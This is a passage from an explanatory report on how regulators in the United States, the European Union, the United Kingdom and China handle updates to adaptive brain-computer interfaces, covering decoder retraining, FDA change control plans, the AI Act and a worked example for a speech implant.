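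### When the user and the decoder both adapt

People can learn to work around a bad decoder. A user whose cursor goes 30 degrees too high can aim 30 degrees lower, and with practice may stop noticing the effort. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues explain in *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) that users of speech BCIs may likewise change their timing or exaggerate whatever the decoder picks up best. When the decoder also adapts, the process is called co-adaptation.

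Co-adaptation can make learning faster, and *Brain-to-Language Decoding* cites a case in which it gave a person stable control through electrodes on the brain's surface. But the user and the decoder can also overcorrect when both respond to the same error. If the cursor goes 30 degrees too high and both correct fully at the same moment, it then goes 30 degrees too low. If both correct fully again, it goes 30 degrees too high, and this can continue indefinitely. If the decoder instead corrects only a third of the error each time, the cursor goes 10 degrees too low, then about 3 degrees too high, and soon settles. A decoder that adapts more slowly can therefore be easier to use than one that always makes the best correction for the latest data.

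Users also change how they use an implant for their own reasons. T15 at first made sounds when he tried to speak, then switched to moving his face silently because it took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In tests with prompted sentences, his accuracy was above 99% when he vocalized and 96.5% when he spoke silently. He reasonably accepted more errors in return for faster and less tiring speech, but measuring accuracy alone would make this change look like a decline.

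Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that because the user and the decoder adapt to each other, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the user, the decoder or a stronger language model. This matters when a maker wants to replace the decoder, because a person who has spent a year learning to use the old one may do worse at first with a version that scored better on recorded data.

### A stimulator that adjusts but does not learn

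Medtronic's adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease also responds to brain signals, but its rule stays the same until someone changes it. A clinician chooses which brain rhythm the device tracks, usually one in the beta range, and sets one or two thresholds and a minimum and maximum current. Medtronic (2025) calls these the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes.

With a single threshold, the current rises towards the maximum while the rhythm is above the threshold and falls towards the minimum while it is below. With two thresholds, the current rises when the rhythm is above the upper one, falls when it is below the lower one and stays the same in between. If the clinician sets the minimum at 2 milliamps and the maximum at 3, the current may change all day but will never leave that range.

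The device therefore adjusts itself but does not learn. A regulator can examine in advance the whole range of current it is permitted to deliver, but not every sentence a learning speech decoder might produce.

Drift can still affect a fixed rule. If scar tissue weakens the recorded rhythm, the rhythm may stay below the threshold even when the patient's symptoms are bad, and the stimulator will then lower the current when it should raise it. The minimum current limits the harm, but the device cannot detect that its threshold is out of date, so a clinician has to notice the problem and reset the threshold.

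The maker can also change the rule itself. When the FDA approved the adaptive mode in 2025, Medtronic made it available to people with Parkinson's who already had one of its Percept stimulators. An implant that had delivered constant stimulation could then become a closed-loop device without another operation.

### Neuralink's retracted threads

Neuralink's implant records through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a hair. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders, had surgery in January 2024. Over the following weeks, a number of threads pulled out of his brain tissue, and his control of a computer cursor got worse. Neuralink disclosed this in May, and the press reported at the time that about 85% of the threads had come out.

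Without operating again, Neuralink made the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved how the decoder turned that activity into cursor movement, and changed the user interface. Neuralink said that Arbaugh's performance then rose above its original level.

This was a good outcome for Arbaugh, who kept a useful implant and avoided more brain surgery. But anyone who looked only at his cursor scores would have concluded that the implant had improved, when it had permanently lost many of its electrodes.

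Recalibration can hide a slower decline in the same way. Suppose an implant goes from 256 working electrodes to 64 over several years. If each electrode has the same amount of independent noise, the noise in their average doubles. Better software may make up for this and keep word accuracy at 97% throughout, but losing another 30 electrodes, which would hardly have mattered at the start, could now leave the user unable to communicate. A language model can make the decline even harder to see, because it can keep producing fluent sentences from weaker signals.

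*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends separately reporting how stable the signals are, how well a frozen decoder performs before any update, and how well the system performs after updating. If only performance after updating stays constant, the software is compensating for something, which may be harmless drift or failing hardware. To tell which, the maker also needs to count working electrodes. Card and colleagues did this for T15 and found that nearly all of his electrodes still detected active neurons after 19 months.

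Makers of approved BCIs should have to do the same. Under the American reporting rules, a company that promises only a certain level of accuracy on its label could argue that its implant has not malfunctioned as long as the software maintains that level. The user might then not learn that the electrodes were failing until recalibration stopped working, with little time to arrange another way to communicate.

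### Who checks each kind of change

The most frequent changes tend to get the least human review. The software may update in the background after every sentence, too often for a person to check each update, so safety depends on the recalibration method and the automatic tests around it. New designs are rarer and easier to review, but they are not always compared thoroughly with the old ones. When Card and colleagues replaced T15's speech decoder with a different type of neural network after 600 days, they saw no temporary drop in performance, but they did not run a formal repeated comparison of the two.

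| Type of change | What changes | How often | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjustment | Stimulation current, within set limits | Throughout the day | A clinician sets the limits and reviews them at visits |
| Correction of averages | The baseline for each signal | Every few minutes or sentences | Usually only the software, using a fixed formula |
| Supervised recalibration | Decoder weights, using known targets | Daily or when needed | The user sees the result immediately |
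| Background recalibration | Decoder weights, using inferred or confirmed answers | As often as every sentence | Automatic tests, if the maker includes them |
| User learning | The user's strategy and brain signals | Over days to months | Often nobody, unless the maker tests for it |
| New decoder design | The type of model or its training method | Every few months or years | The research team in a trial; the maker and usually the FDA after approval |
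| New function | What the implant does, such as closed-loop stimulation | Rarely | The FDA before release, then the clinician who turns it on |

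## Approving changes in advance: the US change control plan

If 500 people had a speech BCI and its maker retrained each person's decoder every week, filing a PMA supplement for every new decoder would mean 26,000 applications a year. US law lets the maker avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

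### Section 515C of the device statute

The FDA proposed change control plans for AI software in 2019, and Congress added them to the device statute in December 2022 as section 515C. Plans are optional, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker with an approved plan does not need a supplement for a change that is "consistent with" it. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff pointed out that the section covers every type of device, not just those with AI, and that makers can already use it.

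The FDA can approve a plan only "if the device remains safe and effective without any change". The most natural reading is that the implant must be good enough to sell as it is, so a company cannot get a weak decoder approved by promising to improve it later. The matching clause for devices with 510(k) clearance, which uses the phrase "without any such change", supports this reading.

Neural drift makes this condition awkward for a BCI. Participant T5's decoder got about a quarter of his words wrong when it was frozen, so an implant like his arguably does not remain effective without any change. The maker can probably treat basic recalibration as part of the device, much like charging its battery, and test it in the pivotal trial. The plan would then cover changes beyond that. But the boundary is unclear, because the FDA also counts "continuous learning" among the changes that a plan can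 cover.

Section 515C lets the FDA attach conditions to a plan but does not oblige it to. The conditions can include labeling that is updated as the device changes, performance standards for each change, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

A company can include a plan in its original PMA application or add one later through a panel-track, 180-day or real-time supplement, so the maker of an implant already on the market could still get one. If the FDA finds the plan inadequate, it can approve the implant once the maker withdraws the plan, so including a plan need not put the whole application at risk.

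### What goes into a plan

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) contains the FDA's non-binding advice on change control plans for AI devices. It has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition. Brown and Szewczyk describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the earlier edition, so the detailed advice from 2024 probably still stands.

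The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Changes that may qualify include retraining on new data to improve performance, support for new hardware or operating systems, and some changes in use, such as improving the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device.

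In the modification protocol, the maker describes what data it will collect for each change, how it will retrain and test the model, what the new version must achieve, and how the update will reach users. The maker must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass mark in advance. If the change itself causes a new version to fail, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

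The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against gradual decline over many small updates.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It also has to cover the hardware. For example, a new decoder might be more accurate because it uses signals from more electrodes, but sending the extra data could drain the implant's battery sooner.

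The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already used a change control plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than it in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. This is a good example to follow for a major new release, but not much of a precedent for an implant that retrains itself at home, because Fibresolve is a locked model that its maker retrains and checks before release.

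### Deviations and intended use

A maker deviates from its plan if it does not or cannot follow it. The FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allowed the maker to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, but the maker had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The maker therefore needed a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

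A device changed in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Seizure is a poor remedy for a device already implanted in a patient, so the agency would probably rely on corrections and on stopping further sales. A maker does not breach the plan if it decides not to make a planned change, or files an ordinary application for it instead.

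A plan also cannot take a device outside its intended use. The FDA generally wants makers to keep the same indications (the conditions and patients the device is for) too, because it finds most changes to them hard to assess in advance. It may make an exception for changes such as adding a compatible component.

Another of the agency's examples shows how strict this is. A company retrains software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The new model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. Because the company's plan included no method for testing predictions, it has to submit a new application before it can advertise this ability, even though the ability is an improvement.

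### Automatic and local changes

The FDA says it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, which software makes by itself, but notes that devices with such updates have "an additional degree of complexity". It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what the updates can do, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. It also encourages early talks about plans in general, and thinks these talks could be especially helpful for implants and other high-risk devices.

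The FDA might still not authorize an implant that retrains itself. In discussing the 2025 guidance, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". In the FDA's examples of retraining, the manufacturer does the retraining.

The FDA calls a change local if it differs between sites or patients, and asks the maker to justify the difference. Whether a change is local is separate from whether it is automatic. A company could automatically send the same update to every implant, or have a technician refit one patient's decoder by hand. Local changes are easy to justify for a BCI, since no two people produce the same signals at the electrodes.

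Testing a local change is harder, because recordings from other people cannot show whether a decoder fitted to one woman's brain works for her. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. This makes sense for software that reads scans, because it shows whether the software works at a new hospital. The maker of a decoder would instead have to test it on new recordings from the same woman and persuade the FDA that this is enough. It could still test the retraining method on people whose data it had not used to develop the method.

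### Few plans, and apparently none for an implant

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a change control plan. They called this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

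That may be too pessimistic, because many of these products use locked models that their makers may rarely want to change, and the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Use may also be growing. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy report, found plans mentioned in the records of 12 of the 86 AI devices authorized that quarter, or 14%. But counting mentions is looser than counting authorized plans, and one quarter is a short period.

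Outsiders often cannot see what the FDA agreed to. Dabek and colleagues found a list of planned changes for 90% of the plans, but a notification plan for only 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The missing parts may well be in the confidential applications. Of the plans that explained how users would learn of changes, 70% relied on labeling or instructions for use, which would be a poor way to tell someone with a speech BCI that their decoder had changed. Only 30% included contacting users directly.

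In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen said the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. MedTech Dive reported at the time that none of the nearly 1,000 authorized AI devices used generative AI. That had changed by June 2026, when the company UpDoc announced clearance for software in which patients interact with a large language model, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

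The statement about adaptive devices still appears to hold as of December 2026. Medtronic's "adaptive" brain stimulator follows a fixed rule, so it is not an exception. There is also no public sign of an authorized plan for a brain implant. All 86 devices in Innolitics' count were authorized through 510(k) or De Novo, so none of those 12 plans was for a device with premarket approval, the usual route for a permanent implant.

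Implant makers have more reason than most companies to want a plan, because without one they would need a PMA supplement for each significant change. BCI companies may therefore still use the option despite its low uptake so far, though the first to apply will have few examples to copy.

### A draft plan for a speech implant

Suppose the FDA is reviewing a speech BCI for people who can no longer speak intelligibly. The maker wants to retrain each user's decoder once a week. A much simplified plan might look like this:

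| Part of the plan | What the maker proposes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each week, software retrains the weights of the user's decoder. The type of neural network, the vocabulary and the language model stay the same. |
| Data | The software trains on sentences the user has confirmed in the past eight weeks. It tests on 300 words of new prompted sentences, including names and medical terms. |
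| Acceptance test | The new decoder gets at most 24 of the 300 words wrong (8%). It makes at most three more errors than the current decoder on the same recordings, and produces no words during five minutes of rest. |
| Update and rollback | The user agrees to each update. The system keeps the last four decoders, and the user or a caregiver can ask for an earlier one at any time. |
| Impact assessment | The main risks are that the decoder learns a repeated mistake, gets worse at rare words, or leaves the user unable to communicate. |

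The limit stays at 24 errors no matter how many updates there are, which protects against gradual decline. Suppose the decoder got 5% of words wrong when the user first received it. A retrained decoder with the same error rate would exceed the limit only about 1% of the time. One with a true error rate of 10% would stay within the limit about one week in seven, but two weeks in a row only about 2% of the time.

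These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, one misread word can cause errors in the rest of the sentence, so the test would be less reliable than calculated. A longer test would help, but at 30 words a minute the test already takes the user ten minutes a week.

The test can also make things worse for the user. Suppose the signals have drifted so far that the current decoder gets 15% of words wrong, and the retrained one gets 9% wrong. The retrained decoder still exceeds the limit, so under the plan the maker cannot install it, and the user is left with the worse one. Refusing an update is not always the safe choice for a decoder, though it is for most software.

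The plan therefore needs a rescue procedure. The software could start a supervised recalibration session and alert the maker's staff if that fails too. The plan could also allow a decoder that improves on the current one but misses the limit to run for two weeks while staff investigate. The maker would have to agree on this with the FDA beforehand, because improvising it later would deviate from the plan.

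The FDA only asks makers to consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for rollback, which means returning devices to a previous version. A decoder saved a month ago may no longer fit the user's brain signals, so before switching, the software should run all the saved decoders on the latest test recordings and restore the one that makes the fewest errors. The user also needs a way to request a rollback without the decoder, such as an eye tracker, since a bad decoder might garble the request.

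### Four changes to the same implant

This plan was written for weekly retraining, so the maker could retrain the decoder each week without submitting a supplement. The change is local because each user gets a different decoder, and partly automatic because software retrains and tests the decoder but the user decides whether to install the new version. The biggest uncertainty is whether the FDA would accept a test on one person's data, and the maker should settle that before the pivotal trial begins.

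If the company then wanted the decoder to retrain after every sentence without asking the user, the plan would not cover the change, even though the data and neural network would be the same. A user who produces 100 sentences a day would go through 700 decoders between weekly tests. The company would generally need to make a new submission to the FDA to change its plan.

Guardrails are harder to design for a decoder that retrains continuously than for a stimulator, where a minimum and maximum current may be enough. A company could limit how far the decoder's weights move between tests, but a small change in the weights might still turn "can" into "can't". Limits on results would be better. The software could check each update against held-back sentences, as participant T15's home system did. It could also return to the last fully tested decoder every week unless the newest one passed the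 full test. The FDA might accept such a plan, but a company cannot be sure that it will.

A change control plan could cover some new language models but not others. If the company retrains the existing type of model on more text, and the model still only chooses between words that the decoder considers likely, the change is specific and testable, so the company could have listed it in the original plan. The test would need to measure accuracy separately for different kinds of words, because an average can hide a loss. If 30 of the 300 test words are names, overall accuracy could rise from 95% to 96% while accuracy on names falls from 80% to 70%. The company might call this an improvement even though it could make it harder for a user to talk about her family.

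A new model that finishes the user's sentences, however, would probably need a new application, because it would bring risks that the plan had not dealt with. The company could argue that the intended use is still communication, but the model would now supply words the user never tried to say, and a test of decoding accuracy does not measure whether she meant them. In one of the FDA's examples, a company cannot use its plan to turn a tool for doctors into one for patients, for the same reason.

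The company would have a further problem if it rented the language model from another firm. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the minutes of an advisory committee meeting, the FDA noted that the general-purpose models underlying such devices "will change over time" and that little may be known about their training data. If the supplier updated its model overnight, the BCI would change without going through any of the tests in its plan. The company would have to use a fixed version, and have a contract that kept that version available until it had tested the next one. The committee wanted makers to tell the FDA whether the models they use are locked. (The FDA also has a separate proposal for generative AI devices.)

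Finally, suppose the implant's electrodes can also deliver current, and the company wants to use them to lift users' moods. A change control plan for a speech BCI cannot cover this, because treating low mood is a new intended use. The company would need a new trial, since evidence that an implant can record speech safely does not show that it can safely stimulate the brain. It would then need a new application or a panel-track supplement, even if users asked for the feature.

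But the law does not stop a plan from covering a device that affects mood. If the FDA had already approved a closed-loop stimulator for depression, its maker could propose retraining the software that detects low mood while keeping the approved limits on the current. That would stay within the intended use. Choosing an acceptance test would be harder, since a patient's mood can take weeks to respond and there is no prompted sentence to compare it with.

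### The Paradromics approval

In August 2026 the FDA allowed Paradromics to let its trial participants use their own computers and phones (Paradromics, 2026). The company's Convey software connects the signals decoded from its Connexus implant to other devices. Once it has completed a deployment and testing process agreed with the FDA, Paradromics can add compatible laptops, tablets and phones without seeking approval for each one.

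This permission resembles a PCCP, since the FDA approved a process instead of every product that might go through it. It is not legally a PCCP, because a PCCP has to be part of an authorization to sell a device and the Connexus is still investigational. The FDA granted the permission for Connect-One, an early feasibility study for which Paradromics received an investigational device exemption in November 2025.

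The permission also covers much less than a plan for a learning decoder would, because it applies to the equipment that receives the implant's output, not to how the decoder interprets brain signals. The people affected are in a study, with researchers following them. A customer who bought the implant might have no such team to notice that a new tablet was causing problems. The company's announcement does not describe the testing process or define "compatible", whereas the FDA recommends that the public documents for a device with a PCCP summarize the planned changes and the tests.

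If the Connexus reaches the market, Paradromics could ask for a PCCP that does much the same thing. The FDA has described a very similar hypothetical case, in which the maker of software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions has a plan to support more phones, as long as their cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker can add two new phones that meet it without a new application. Adding a heat-sensing camera requires a new application because it is a different technology that the plan doesn't cover.

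A phone can also change after it passes the test, and Abbott's MRI-mode recall showed that an operating system update can cause trouble. The FDA lists updated operating systems among the changes a plan may cover. A plan for a BCI should therefore require the maker to repeat its tests when a major update comes out, ideally before users install it. The plan should also require the maker to supply every user with a backup device, because the maker cannot stop a phone from updating itself.

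### Foreseen changes with unforeseen effects

A plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer can describe and test in advance, so it is better suited to maintaining a decoder than to redesigning it. This is a serious limit in such a fast-moving field. If T15's implant had been on the market with a plan that covered only weekly retraining, the plan would not have allowed the later switch to a different type of neural network. The FDA asks for a justification of each specific change to a network's architecture, which a manufacturer cannot give for an architecture that does not exist yet.

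This limit is reasonable. If a plan let a company make any change it later judged an improvement, the FDA would be approving the company rather than the device. A new kind of decoder deserves a fresh review, which the company can seek by filing a PMA supplement.

The greater danger is that an expected change has an effect that the tests miss. Suppose weekly retraining makes the speech decoder more sensitive, and it begins to pick up sentences that the user is only rehearsing in her head. The prompted sentences would not reveal this, because she is trying to say every one of them. The five minutes of rest might, but only if she was thinking in words at the time. Each new decoder could therefore pass its test and comply fully with the plan while still picking up sentences she did not intend to say.

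The FDA might not find out for a long time that a maker has changed a device under its plan. The agency expects the maker to document the change in the company's own quality records. If the maker later files a new application, it should summarize the changes made so far, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. A year of updates could therefore pass without anyone outside the company looking at them together.

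Section 515C lets the FDA make notification a condition of the plan. For a speech BCI, the agency could require a report whenever an unusual number of users go back to an earlier decoder. If one user goes back, the cause may be a shifted electrode or a temporary problem. If 20 of 500 users go back within a few days, the retraining method is the more likely cause, and the company should stop using that method until it knows what went wrong.

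## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China treat AI updates

A company with an authorized change control plan in the United States still has to satisfy other regulators before it sends the same update to users abroad. In the EU and the UK, a private organization paid by the company usually decides whether to approve the update. In China, the national regulator decides.

### Changing a certified implant in the EU

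Before a Class III implant goes on sale in the EU, a notified body normally examines its design and issues a certificate. Under Annex IX of the device regulation, the maker must then tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the implant's safety, performance or conditions for use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, and the maker must wait for approval in either case.

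A company that modifies its own implant can rely on the earlier clinical evidence instead of running a new trial if the notified body agrees that the two versions are equivalent. The American 180-day supplement works in much the same way.

The regulation does not list which software changes need approval. EU guidance on devices still sold under the previous rules generally treats a changed algorithm as significant and a simple bug fix as minor, which gives some indication of how a notified body would judge changes to a new implant's software.

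Retraining fits these rules badly because its purpose is to affect performance. Read literally, Annex IX could require approval for every weekly refit of every user's decoder. It is more practical for the notified body to certify the retraining method and its limits as part of the implant, so that each refit counts as the certified device working as designed. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, left this option open in a 2024 questionnaire on AI devices. Its members consider a device that learns in use certifiable only if the maker keeps it within the range validated in the technical documentation.

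### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment. Every Class III implant needs this assessment. The high-risk label does not change the implant's device class.

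*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the EU's definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A speech decoder probably still qualifies, since its user may depend on it to call for help. A maker could more plausibly describe built-in sentence completion as a convenience. But if the maker sold the same software as a separate accessory, it would be a device in its own right and therefore high-risk.

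The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after sale, Article 15 also requires its maker to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. For example, a speech decoder might turn "Maren" into "Karen" and then train on its own mistake.

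Under Article 43, high-risk AI needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. For AI that keeps learning, changes do not count if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. In the same documentation, the maker must explain how the system will stay compliant. The 2026 amendments changed another paragraph of Article 43 but not this exemption.

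The exemption resembles an American change control plan but covers continued learning more explicitly. However, it removes only the need for a new assessment under the AI Act. Weekly retraining could qualify for the exemption and still need approval under the device regulation.

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is the official question-and-answer guidance on how the two laws fit together. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that it covers predetermined changes as well as risk and conformity assessment. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that makers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical documentation and monitoring, as long as they fully meet both sets of requirements. A BCI maker could therefore describe its retraining method once and ask the notified body to assess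 it under both laws. The guidance is not binding, so the maker should get the notified body's agreement before its main trial.

The guidance also covers the non-medical products in Annex XVI of the device regulation. AI in a magnetic headset for concentration could therefore be high-risk under the AI Act, while AI in an enhancement implant that falls outside the device regulation would not be classified as high-risk by this route.

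### Which dates have moved

The EU's high-risk rules for AI in medical devices are due to apply from August 2, 2028. The original date was August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it. In March 2026, the certification company DQS described the device regulation as the only route to certification, and that is still true in December.

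Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. This is mostly fair for implants, but one new provision could matter. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that makers can be excused from the overlapping duties. Some of the rules for implants may therefore be narrowed before they apply.

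The law also favors companies that reach the market early. If a maker sells the first unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Suppose one company launches a speech BCI in July 2028 and another launches a similar one that September. Only the second has to comply from the start. If the first company retrains its decoder weekly by the same method, that probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but switching to a new type of neural network probably would. The company would then have a reason to delay releasing a better decoder.

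Notified bodies designated under the device regulation can assess AI requirements for now if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

The AI Act divides product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. DigitalEurope (2026), a technology industry association, explains that products under Section A, including medical devices, must meet both the AI Act and their own product law. Products under Section B must meet the AI requirements only once the EU has written those requirements into their product law.

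On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed moving the device regulation to Section B (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to make the move sooner, through the AI Act amendments, but the deal it reached with member states on May 7 moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) called this "not the outcome" the device industry had sought. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

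The Commission's proposal is still pending as part of a wider reform of device law that would also end fixed five-year recertification, according to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final version before the reform can become law.

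After the move, most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to implants. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles apply directly. The duties on data, oversight and feedback loops would lapse until the EU added equivalents to device law. Article 43's exemption for planned learning would also lapse, leaving BCI makers with only the device regulation's broad rule on changes. The reform would therefore help these makers most if the final text lets a notified body approve a whole plan of changes at once.

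DigitalEurope denies that the move amounts to deregulation. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act altogether. Both groups have a commercial interest, since device companies pay for assessments and testing organizations sell them. The main difficulty is when replacement rules would apply. For machinery, the EU required them to apply by August 2, 2028. For medical devices, one commentator told Medical Device Network that it was uncertain "how, when or even whether" all the AI requirements would be carried over. A gap would matter less for Class III implants than for simpler software, because a notified body already examines the implants' design. But the device regulation has no rules specifically for a decoder that learns from its own errors.

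### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies if the technique materially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as a technology that could make such manipulation easier, so the ban can apply to an implant.

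If a company secretly tuned a speech BCI's suggestions so that users agreed to expensive purchases they would otherwise have refused, this would probably be illegal, provided the losses were large enough. The ban would be much harder to apply to a model that happened to make its users sound more agreeable, because there may be no manipulative technique and no significant harm. The preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, so a stimulator that relieves a consenting patient's depression is not banned for changing how the patient behaves.

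On a literal reading, moving medical devices to Section B would exempt an implant's AI from the ban on manipulation. The ban is in Article 5, which is not on the list of articles that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. A court might resist that reading, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding Article 5 to the list.

### The United Kingdom

British device law still rests largely on older EU directives. Private approved bodies, the counterparts of notified bodies, certify implants under the supervision of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A maker needs its approved body's agreement before making a design change that may affect an implant's compliance with the essential safety and performance requirements. Great Britain also accepts devices with valid EU certificates, so a BCI maker may not need a separate British decision. Northern Ireland follows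 EU device rules.

The MHRA supports change plans and published five principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada in October 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles fit the American system closely, but they are not law. The UK appears to have no equivalent of section 515C, which gives an authorized plan legal force in the United States, so an approved body does not have to accept a plan.

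The MHRA also has a project on adaptive AI called Ship of Theseus, after the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced. A regulator faces a similar question when a decoder has changed so often that little of the original is left.

The MHRA began its AI Airlock programme in 2024 to work with developers, approved bodies and the health service to find out what evidence AI devices need. Taking part does not authorize a product for sale. One of the five technologies in the pilot was a system for detecting when hospital AI gets worse over time, but none was a brain implant. The programme would be a good place to test whether recordings from one person are enough to validate that person's decoder.

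### China

In China, the maker of a Class III device must apply to the National Medical Products Administration before making a substantive change that could affect safety or effectiveness. Under the agency's 2022 guidance on AI devices, a change to the algorithm itself, such as the structure of a neural network, is usually a major update and needs approval. Retraining the same algorithm on more data is a major update if performance differs significantly from that of the registered version. The maker can handle a minor update through its own quality system and report it with its next application.

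Under the guidance, makers of devices that learn by themselves should switch self-learning off, or let it run without using the results on patients until they have checked the new version and, where necessary, obtained approval. This approach suits software that reads scans better than it suits a BCI. A maker could argue that routine recalibration only fits the device to its user. That argument is reasonable for a short session with known targets, but weaker for a decoder that retrains in the background on its user's conversations.

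China's documents on BCIs do not settle how AI updates should be treated. The country's first industry standard for BCI medical devices, in effect since January 2026, covers terminology. Chen and colleagues describe separate review criteria for implanted neurostimulators. These criteria cover the body's reaction to the materials, performance before human trials and long-term safety. Chen and colleagues also list the conditions a device must meet to count as a BCI, none of which concerns how the decoder may change later.

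### A speech implant that retrains every week

Suppose the maker of the speech BCI with 500 users and weekly retraining wants to sell it in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China. The type of neural network, the vocabulary and the acceptance test stay the same.

| | Before the first sale | Each weekly retraining | New type of neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A notified body certifies the implant, after consulting an expert panel on the clinical evidence where required | No separate approval if the notified body has certified the retraining method; otherwise approval may be needed each time | The notified body approves it before release |
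| UK | An approved body certifies it, or the maker relies on an EU certificate | Probably the same as in the EU, depending on the body that certified the implant | The approved body, or the notified body behind the EU certificate, approves it before release |
| China | The national regulator registers it | The maker checks each new decoder before use; the regulator must approve it first if performance has changed significantly | The regulator approves it before release |

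From August 2028, the notified body would also check the implant against the AI Act, unless the grace period applies or the EU has moved medical devices to Section B. If the maker had described the retraining in its original documentation, the weekly updates would not require a new assessment under that Act.

The Chinese test would be hard to apply to individual decoders. If the maker compared each new decoder with the registered version at the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 would show a significant difference by chance, even if accuracy never changed. If 500 users each received a new decoder every week, there would be about 1,300 false alarms a year, and each could require an application. Testing every version on the same old recordings would not help, because of neural drift.

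The maker could instead ask the Chinese regulator to judge the retraining method on results pooled across users, with a fixed minimum accuracy for each person. Without its agreement, the maker might have to retrain less often in China than in Europe. Identical implants could then perform differently in the two places, and safety data from one would be a poor guide to safety in the other.

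## Effects on mood, agency and identity that device tests can miss

Regulators judge an update to an implant mainly by how well the implant performs its task, such as decoding words or controlling tremor. But an implant can perform that task well and still change its user in ways the user would not have chosen. A stimulator with no faults might stop a man's tremor but also make him reckless with money.

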